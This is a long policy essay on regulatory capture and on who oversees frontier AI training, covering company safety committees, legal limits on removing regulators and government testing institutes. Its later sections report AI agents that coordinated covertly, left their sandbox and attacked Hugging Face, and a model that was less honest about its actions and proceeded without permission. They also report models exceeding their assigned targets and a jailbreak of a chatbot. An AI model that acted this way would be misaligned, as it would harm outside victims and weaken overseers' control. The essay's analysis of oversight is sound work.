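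The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, was the harshest. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew of this result, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also described occasions when FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists.

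An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA should improve it rather than abandon it. The committee could point to the very low number of fatal accidents on American airlines in the preceding decade.

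Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. This was fraud, and better access to information might have been enough to protect the FAA from it. The cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists are closer to capture, because those managers had the facts. But managers may overrule specialists for good technical reasons, and Carpenter and Moss would want evidence that Boeing's pressure explained the pattern.

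In December 2020 Congress let the FAA keep delegating work to manufacturers' employees, but the agency must now approve each of those employees, and manufacturers may not interfere with their work. Boeing still pays the employees who act for the FAA at the company, so one who delays a profitable aircraft still has to consider what Boeing will think of her later.

### When the government captures its own panel

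Industry influence usually builds up slowly, through hiring, lobbying and habit, but a government can quickly change a panel it appoints. Although Carpenter and Moss wrote mainly about industry, their standard for capture also applies when the influence comes from a minister. An investigator would look for a lasting shift in the panel's advice away from its legal purpose, and ask whether the minister chose members to produce that shift.

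In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends how Americans should use vaccines. He said that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of them known for criticising vaccines or vaccination policy. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that every baby be vaccinated against hepatitis B at birth.

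Kennedy dismissed every member, including those without ties to drug companies, although recusal would have dealt with the members who had them. Together with the choice of successors and the change in advice, this makes a fairly strong case that he wanted different conclusions. His defenders can say that he was ending capture by drug companies, and elected governments are entitled to choose their advisers. Whether the new advice departs from the public interest is a medical question, and major medical societies have said that it does.

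The dismissal of the whole National Science Board in April 2026 is harder to classify. The board oversees the National Science Foundation and advises the president and Congress. Its members serve staggered six-year terms, so a president normally replaces a third of them every two years. Removing all 22 at once defeated that design. Their successors will know that a board that displeases the president can be dismissed, but only their work can show whether they give worse advice.

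Panel members can also be removed more quietly. In 2014 NIH ended the service of 11 long-standing NSABB members by appointing replacements. A routine change of membership can look the same on paper as a purge, which is another reason to publish terms of office in advance.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Hanson said his dismissal was contrary to law. Like the heads of many other American commissions, NRC commissioners had for-cause protection, which meant the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

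On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that this protection is unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition regulator. President Trump had dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that Congress had relied on for ninety years when creating independent commissions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president alone, so anyone who wields part of it must answer to the president, who must be free to dismiss them. The Court counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as executive power.

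The Court ruled only on the FTC, but dozens of bodies have similar removal protections, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably remove their members at will. The NRC would be hard to distinguish from the FTC because it writes binding rules and grants licences. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, because of its distinct history. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

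A new US licensing board for AI would have no such history. If it could refuse a licence, its members would be exercising power over private companies, and Congress probably could not protect them from dismissal by the president. A purely advisory panel might have a better claim to protection because it compels nobody, but the Court did not say where executive power ends.

The ruling also threatens the Risky Research Review Act's limits on removing board members. One could argue that the ruling doesn't apply because the board would control federal grants, not private conduct, but deciding how agencies may spend money also looks like executive power.

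Congress can also require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or more than a simple majority. Suppose an AI board has five seats, no more than three for one party, and needs four votes to grant a licence. If a president dismissed the two members from the other party, the board could not license anyone. Whether this protects the board depends on what happens when it does nothing. If training without a licence were illegal, a president who wanted training to continue would have to keep some opponents on the board. But if companies could train until the board voted to stop them, they would benefit from an empty board. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules can also prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

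The ruling does not bind other countries, and it does not apply to a committee that a company sets up by contract.

### Who would staff, fund and inform an AI licensing regulator?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a Senate subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing by an independent oversight body in a framework they published that September. After *Slaughter*, such a body could be independent of the companies but would have little independence from the president.

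The agency's first difficulty would be staffing, because it would need people who understand frontier training, and some of them would come from the companies it licenses. Kwak's work suggests that which side regulators identify with matters as much as their finances. He contrasts bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, where many people apply because they want to protect the environment. An AI regulator could recruit some of its staff from safety research, computer security and accident investigation, where people build their reputations by finding faults. Such staff might be too quick to see danger, so the agency should not rely on them alone.

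The nuclear funding model is better than the banking one. Congress could charge every licensed developer a compulsory fee and set the agency's budget itself. Only one regulator should oversee a given training run, because a company that could choose between two would favour the more lenient one. The agency should have no duty to promote American AI. A department that builds AI systems for its own research, or that has promised the country a lead over China, would have the same conflict of interest as the old Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

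The 737 MAX case is the best guide to how a regulator should get information from a developer. A regulator would need the staff of a second company to repeat all of the developer's work. It could let some of the developer's staff certify routine matters, provided that it chose them itself and could question them without their managers present. The regulator should itself make the judgments that could lead to disaster if they were wrong, such as whether the sandbox would contain the AI, and it should see raw test results as well as the company's summary. A record of every case in which a manager overruled a specialist, with the reasons, would let inspectors look for patterns later.

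Critics expect licensing to protect the largest companies. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, argued in 2023 that big firms were playing up the danger of extinction to win rules that would hurt open-source competitors. This is Stigler's argument almost unchanged, since a licence directly controls entry and the firms that would hold the first licences were among those asking for licensing. Peltzman's version does not depend on bad faith. If preparing an application costs $20 million, it takes 4% of a $500 million budget and 40% of a $50 million one.

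Supporters reply that a threshold can exempt small developers. Altman told the senators that he did not want the rules to burden start-ups or open-source projects below the threshold. Few companies that could afford to train a leading model would find the application too expensive. This argument is convincing when the law takes effect but weakens over time, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls and a threshold based on capability would gradually take in smaller developers. Licence holders would also have a motive to resist raising the threshold.

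A further reply is that the industry would still be involved in politics without a regulator. Companies can lobby for weak rules as well as for rules that keep competitors out, and critics who watch only for barriers to entry may overlook this. A large developer might seek both through a licence that is costly to obtain but rarely refused to existing holders. To detect this, an outsider would need data on the agency's refusals by applicant size, the conditions it imposed, and how often it later relaxed them.

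Supporters also have to accept that making AI safer may reduce competition. If a small company cannot afford to contain a dangerous model, a rule that keeps it from training one serves its purpose, even though its larger rivals gain. Carpenter and Moss would not call that capture unless those rivals had pushed the requirement beyond what was needed for safety. The agency could make a charge of capture easier to test by publishing the reason for each requirement and letting small developers propose a cheaper way to meet it.

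## Safety committees inside AI companies

No American agency licenses frontier training, so for now the only people who can refuse a training run before it starts work for the developer or sit on a board above it. Generally, staff groups assess a model's risks, executives decide how to respond, and a board committee or trust oversees the executives. Staff may see every warning sign, but they can lose their jobs for insisting on a pause, and the directors who can vote to dismiss the chief executive may never hear about the warning signs.

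### Who assesses, decides and oversees

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes three layers of review. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Sandhini Agarwal, a long-serving employee, chaired the advisory group in April 2025 and that the group's leadership rotated every year. OpenAI intended the rotation to balance experience with fresh views, but a chair with a one-year term has little time to gain the standing to resist a launch.

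The other large developers have similar arrangements, at least in their written policies. The table is based on policies from 2025, some of which the companies have since changed.

| Company | Who assesses | Who decides | Who oversees |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the foundation's board |
| Anthropic | Staff who test models and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company board and Long-Term Benefit Trust |
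| Google DeepMind | Staff who test models | Councils of senior staff | Board of its parent company, Alphabet |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A leadership team | Company board |
| xAI | Employees responsible for particular risks | Executives | Company board |

Internal councils at Google DeepMind review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, leads the council for the most advanced systems. Meta's 2025 framework, which covers training directly, calls for the company to stop developing a model if it could make a catastrophe possible and staff cannot make it safe. The company's own leaders make that judgment.

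The boards of these companies could legally stop a training run. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of its shareholder votes, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control a majority of Alphabet's. Elon Musk controls xAI. Directors who stopped a run against these men's wishes could soon lose their seats. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to place some oversight outside the control of executives and investors.

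### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board created a safety committee in May 2024 and made the chief executive, Sam Altman, a member. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined that August, when OpenAI (2024) described the committee's job as making recommendations on critical safety and security decisions. Altman was therefore helping to advise the board on projects he ran. He left the committee in September, and Kolter became its chair. A year later, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) described a panel of four. The other three members, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general, also sat on the company's board.

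The board set out the committee's authority in a decision of September 2024. That authority became part of an agreement with state officials in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that has to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for a set of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records those about safety, which largely confirm powers that the committee already had:

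- The committee belongs to the foundation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and receives the safety information that its directors receive.
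- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.

The memorandum does not make clear whether the committee can stop training. It mentions halting only in connection with releases. But the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and its approval right, read broadly, would cover the decision to start a dangerous training run. The contract might settle the question, but it is not public. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report from a coalition that criticised the restructuring, points out that OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the relevant clauses.

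### How independent is the committee?

Kolter does not sit on the company's board, which is a real safeguard, but at first he was the only foundation director of whom that was true. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) required at least one more within a year. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has since joined the foundation's board and the committee, and is only an observer on the company's board. California's version asks for a "current" director to serve on the foundation's board alone. This could mean that a sitting director had to give up a seat on the company's board, in which case Christiano's arrival would not meet the requirement. If the other three members of the committee have not changed, most of its members still serve on both boards.

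Directors who sit on both boards owe loyalty to the foundation's mission and also help to run a business. The company's board decides which of its members count as independent. According to Not For Private Gain, two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. When Kolter joined the board, he was chief technical adviser to Gray Swan, an AI security start-up, and such firms may want AI developers as clients.

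The foundation also owns a large part of the company it oversees. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) put the stake at about 26%, worth $130 billion, and by September 2026 its value had risen to nearly $200 billion. If a delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose almost $2 billion on paper, about twice the $1 billion minimum it had set for a year's spending. The directors would not lose this money personally, but they would have less to give to causes they care about. This gives them a reason to avoid delays, especially when the loss is certain but the danger is uncertain. The stake also gives them a reason to be careful, because a catastrophe would cost the foundation far more.

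The members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the foundation's staff helps them oversee the company. Under the memorandum, the company must provide the people and resources that the foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company board that would receive such a demand. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization", although the foundation's committee can overrule the company on safety.

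Even so, the committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter told O'Brien that its proceedings were confidential and would not say whether it had ever halted a release. Six months later, he had to testify in a lawsuit that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had brought against Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The lack of resistance could mean that the executives respect the committee or that it has never asked for anything very expensive. The public still does not know which models the committee delayed or for how long, and might not have learned of the delays at all without the lawsuit.

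### The warnings before the pauses

The best test of OpenAI's three layers came in the weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May. Not For Private Gain uses OpenAI's disclosures and press reports to reconstruct what happened next. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed the evaluations three days later. The systems that monitor a model's written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible for the attack, and by then Hugging Face had made it public.

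Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two employees had emailed senior executives months earlier, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved.

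The first layer therefore had much of the information, and the second had the authority to act on it. It is unclear whether the committee knew any of this information. Kolter is entitled to the information the company shares with its directors, so if executives did not tell the directors about the message board, he had no automatic right to hear about it. A right to question staff and read incident logs directly would close this gap.

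### Who ordered the pauses?

OpenAI then stopped work several times. In July it paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks, and restored limited access after adding tests and closer monitoring. In August it halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until restarting it on 28 August. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days, and cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

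OpenAI does not appear to have said who made any of these decisions, and its announcements mostly use "we" or "the company". In November, OpenAI said that its judgments about whether a model is safe enough to advance "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves open whether either body considered a particular pause.

More is known about OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company said the case was separate from the training pause. Altman presented the cancellation as a normal business decision about a model that would not have served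 users well. The safety staff evidently found the problem, but it is unclear whether they, Altman or the committee made the final decision.

The committee got one publicly announced task, overseeing OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. That is a sensible job for it, but it came after the harm. There is no public sign that it ordered a pause or had to approve the restart of the largest run. Restarts deserve at least as much scrutiny as pauses, because the pressure to catch up is greatest then.

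The reviewers also lacked an up-to-date standard. In September 2026, OpenAI's framework still did not specify the safeguards that a "Critical" model needs during development, although the company had already given its Astra model that rating for cyber abilities. The framework, dated April 2025, did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had promised in August to update it, but until it did, staff had to decide which safeguards were sufficient when they already had the model.

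### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave part of the third layer to people with no financial stake in the company. It set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 with five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. Under the original plan, the number of directors it elects would grow in stages to a majority of the board.

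The trustees are more independent than OpenAI's committee in that they own no part of the company and its executives do not choose them. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust's early choices for the board included Jay Kreps, who ran a data company, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix. Both had experience running a technology business, but neither was known for work on AI safety, so trustees without a financial interest do not necessarily appoint safety specialists.

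The trust cannot veto a training run. If its members learned that a run had become dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it or replace enough directors to change the board's decision. The power to replace directors lets the trust shape the company over several years, but the trust can't do much in an emergency.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy governs individual models. Under the 2025 version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the main decisions, and high-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause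 if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and its rivals do not, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But the change makes the overseers' job harder. Under the old policy, a trustee could ask whether the company was keeping a written promise. She would now also have to judge how far ahead Anthropic was, and the executives have both the best information about that and the strongest reason to say the lead is small. The 2025 policy let the board make amendments after consulting the trust, so the trustees could argue against such a change but not veto it.

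Not For Private Gain reports that Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, after staff accidentally left them in an unsandboxed environment. The trustees could not have prevented such a configuration error, but their task was to ask afterwards why nobody had noticed it and whether anyone had fixed the cause. Outsiders have little means of finding out whether the trustees asked.

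### Who would judge a safety case for training?

According to 卜, the procedure that OpenAI proposed in September 2026 would give a veto over a frontier reinforcement learning run to a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The training team would have to respond to the dissenting report, and the senior leader in charge would be held accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The Safety and Security Committee could read the safety case but could not veto the run, and auditors would get enough access to check the safety case.

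Giving each judge a veto makes the procedure more cautious than a majority vote. Suppose each of the three has an independent 50% chance of recognising a dangerous run. At least one will stop it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), while a majority would stop it only half the time. Vetoes also block more safe runs. If each judge wrongly objects to 10% of them, at least one will object to 27% (1 − 0.9³), compared with about 3% for a majority. The extra caution is worthwhile when a mistake could be irreversible. But three executives who read the same file and probably answer to the same chief executive are unlikely to be fully independent, so their vetoes would stop fewer than 87.5% of dangerous runs.

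Fixed rules would leave less to discretion. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends measuring how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and setting thresholds that would block progress. An executive under pressure can convince herself that mixed evidence is reassuring, but overriding a threshold leaves a record.

Safety cases came from industries in which someone outside the company judges them. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to get a regulator to accept their safety cases before they could run their platforms. But several organisations can still fail together, as they did with a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the manufacturer, the defence ministry and an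 outside adviser had all handled the aircraft's safety case badly because they assumed that an aircraft with a long flying record was "safe anyway". A team that has trained many models without a disaster could easily make the same assumption about the next one.

Safety cases may not suit AI yet. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system and then specify its operating conditions. They usually consider harm from intended use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face left the environment OpenAI had designed for them and did things nobody had asked them to do, so a safety case limited to the intended conditions would have missed the danger. OpenAI concedes part of this and says that safety cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power are a goal to work towards. thezvi doubts that even all the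 items on OpenAI's list together would make a convincing case for a sufficiently advanced model.

These doubts affect who should judge whether a run is safe, because sometimes the right verdict will be that no available evidence can show that it is. A chief scientist would find this much harder to say about her own company's main project than would someone whose career does not depend on it. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and members of the technical staff. The committee is the most natural addition, because its members already have a duty to ignore shareholders' profits on safety questions, though they would need their own staff to assess the evidence properly. A veto for technical staff would make use of their knowledge, but an employee who used it would need protection from dismissal.

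### What insiders do better

The strongest argument for internal review is speed. Under rules OpenAI introduced in August 2026, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security. The ITPRB, by comparison, has 90 days to consider a virus experiment. An outside panel could approve a training plan and set conditions, but it could not monitor the run overnight.

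Insiders also know where to look for problems. OpenAI's staff found GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty in their own tests, and the company cancelled the release without outsiders having to force it. Altman's explanation suggests that the model was also a poor product, which would have made the decision easier. The training pauses are better evidence of restraint because they were expensive. Help Net Security reports that safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered, and that many Astra workloads had to wait while staff moved them to more secure systems. However, most of these measures came after the attack had become a public scandal. They show that a company can restrain itself under public scrutiny, but the evaluations in early July show that it can fail to do so without that scrutiny.

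### When a board or a council says no

In March 2019, Google announced an ethics council of eight outsiders to advise on its use of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The members had never worked for Google, but they had no fixed terms, no legal powers and no say in whether the council continued. The employees' objections may have been justified, but a company with this much control could also close a council because it disliked the council's advice.

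OpenAI's board had far more power when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It controlled the company through the nonprofit, and investors had no vote. The directors said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, had offered them jobs. Many employees were also waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

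A law firm that reviewed the crisis for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety. Others sometimes describe the crisis as a safety board losing to commercial interests. The two explanations overlap, because Helen Toner, one of the directors, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The legal right to dismiss the chief executive was of little use to a board that staff and investors would not follow and that had not explained itself to them. The power to delay a single model is easier to use because it does not threaten anyone's job, which may be why Kolter's committee met no resistance.

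Employees who raise concerns have less protection than directors. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They then wrote an open letter to the board, both safety committees and another advisory council, asking the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company's response that the researchers had broken rules on sensitive information and that their dismissal was unrelated to their safety concerns. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left at about the same time. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he blamed the company's culture more than any missing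 rule and wanted AI companies to copy the layers of redundant protection in nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

OpenAI may be right about the three researchers, but outsiders cannot check, and other employees have to decide whether to speak up without knowing if it is. The Safety and Security Committee could reduce this uncertainty by reviewing every dismissal of a safety employee before it takes effect. The details could stay private, but staff would know that someone other than their managers had looked at the reasons.

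## Government AI institutes as reviewers

Britain set up an AI institute in 2023, and the United States soon followed. Both institutes employ specialists who test frontier models but do not work for a developer. They mainly test finished or nearly finished models, and neither institute appears to have examined a plan before training began. They are still natural candidates for reviewing training plans, because few other public bodies have handled the most capable models.

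The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The American one is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after President Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order.

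### Staff, money and legal standing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its website reports more than 100 technical staff with experience in companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency. Its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a newspaper profile in The Star, also lists weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers among the staff. Few review panels could match this mix of people who understand training and people who understand what a dangerous model could do.

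CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That would cover 50 salaries of $200,000, with nothing left for computing.

Federal salaries normally stop a little below that level. UK AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000, including an allowance on top of civil service rates. Frontier developers can offer experienced researchers several times as much, so both institutes depend on people who will accept less. One of them is Xander Davies, a 25-year-old Harvard graduate who leads a UK AISI team that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He told The Star that he had chosen the institute over a technology job in San Francisco.

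CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

Neither institute appears to have a statute that fixes its powers, budget or leadership. A minister could close or redirect either one without asking the legislature. The NSABB has more legal protection because Congress at least requires it to exist.

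### What developers have agreed to

Developers voluntarily give CAISI access to their unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that both later accepted updated versions reflecting the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

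NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI may evaluate a model before and after its release, in a classified setting if necessary. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not seen. The announcement does not mention training plans.

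UK AISI also works by agreement with developers. The British government has signed legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the 2025–26 annual report of its parent department, DSIT.

In June 2026 President Trump added a second American route for government review. His executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with a model before they release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that officials had also considered making government approval mandatory. The signed order forbids its use to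 impose licensing.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks, decides which models are capable enough to qualify. It uses a classified benchmark that it develops with NIST and the federal cybersecurity agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* warns that this creates a process parallel to CAISI's cyber testing and could leave companies unsure which agency to work with.

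Outsiders cannot judge how well the new process works. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the testing framework was confidential and that neither the companies nor the government had to publish results or reveal who had taken part. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive", but a reviewed company's satisfaction is weak evidence that the review was good.

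None of these arrangements gives a government a say before training. A 30-day window shortly before release opens long after the developer has chosen the training tasks and built the sandbox.

### What the tests have found

UK AISI's work in 2026 shows considerable skill at finding out what a model can do. In April it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company.

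The institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, would go beyond its assigned targets without being asked. The testers switched off OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests. In 29.2% of runs, the model went outside those targets and carried out a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

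UK AISI also tests safeguards. Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute tells the company what it found, and the company tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

In 2026, CAISI published assessments of Chinese models. It judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models after testing it in fields such as cybersecurity, software engineering and mathematics. It also assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Z.ai had published the model's weights, so CAISI could test it without the company's permission. But an American developer that disliked a published assessment could refuse to share its next unreleased model, and CAISI could not force it to.

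### From testing a model to judging a plan

The institutes have data that can help forecast what a planned model will be able to do. UK AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report found that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. At that rate, the tasks would become about 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with eight times as long if the doubling time were four months. Later measurements have pointed to faster growth, so a reviewer who relied on the earlier trend would have underestimated what a new model could do.

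The result of even a good test of an existing model depends on how much the tester spends. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports a July 2026 warning from UK AISI that low-budget evaluations can understate a model's cyber abilities, because a model may succeed with more computing power where it had failed with less. A reviewer with CAISI's budget would therefore be more likely to underestimate the model that a training plan starts from, and then its successor.

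Most of the institutes' published tests also provide little evidence about the developer's alignment training, containment and monitoring. A model's score on a simulated attack does not show whether future training tasks will reward cheating, whether the developer's sandbox has a security flaw, or whether anyone will read an alert that arrives overnight.

The same staff could examine much of this before a run. They could read a sample of the training tasks and try to earn high scores dishonestly, as a model might. CAISI has already published research on how AI agents cheat in evaluations. The staff could also run the most capable existing model in the empty sandbox to test whether it can escape. To test the monitoring, they could plant suspicious behaviour without warning the night shift and time the response. UK AISI has published research on what a safety case for an advanced model should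 contain, which would help its staff assess a developer's safety case.

These tests would be far more intrusive than borrowing a model, because they would require access to the developer's training code, computers and employees. A tester can study a model on a government server for 30 days, but has to test a sandbox where the company built it. Developers also change tasks and safeguards during a training run, so some of the evidence would be out of date within weeks, and an institute that reviewed the plan would have to review it again when it changed.

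UK AISI's Astra result shows how model testing could inform the review of training plans. In more than a quarter of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, which is a strong warning about containment during any further training. A plan reviewer with that figure could require a stronger sandbox before the next training run began. The public learned the figure on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI started releasing Astra, and nothing in the published arrangements required OpenAI to consider it in later training.

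### Dependence on companies and ministers

Voluntary access puts an institute in a weak position when it has bad news. A company can delay access, offer a less capable version or stop cooperating, and the institute's staff know this when they decide how bluntly to write. Companies also have reasons to cooperate, because they get free testing by skilled people and a public refusal would look bad after the incidents of 2026. These incentives are strongest when the findings are easy to act on. A finding that a flagship training run should not start would strain the relationship much more than a list of weaknesses in a chatbot.

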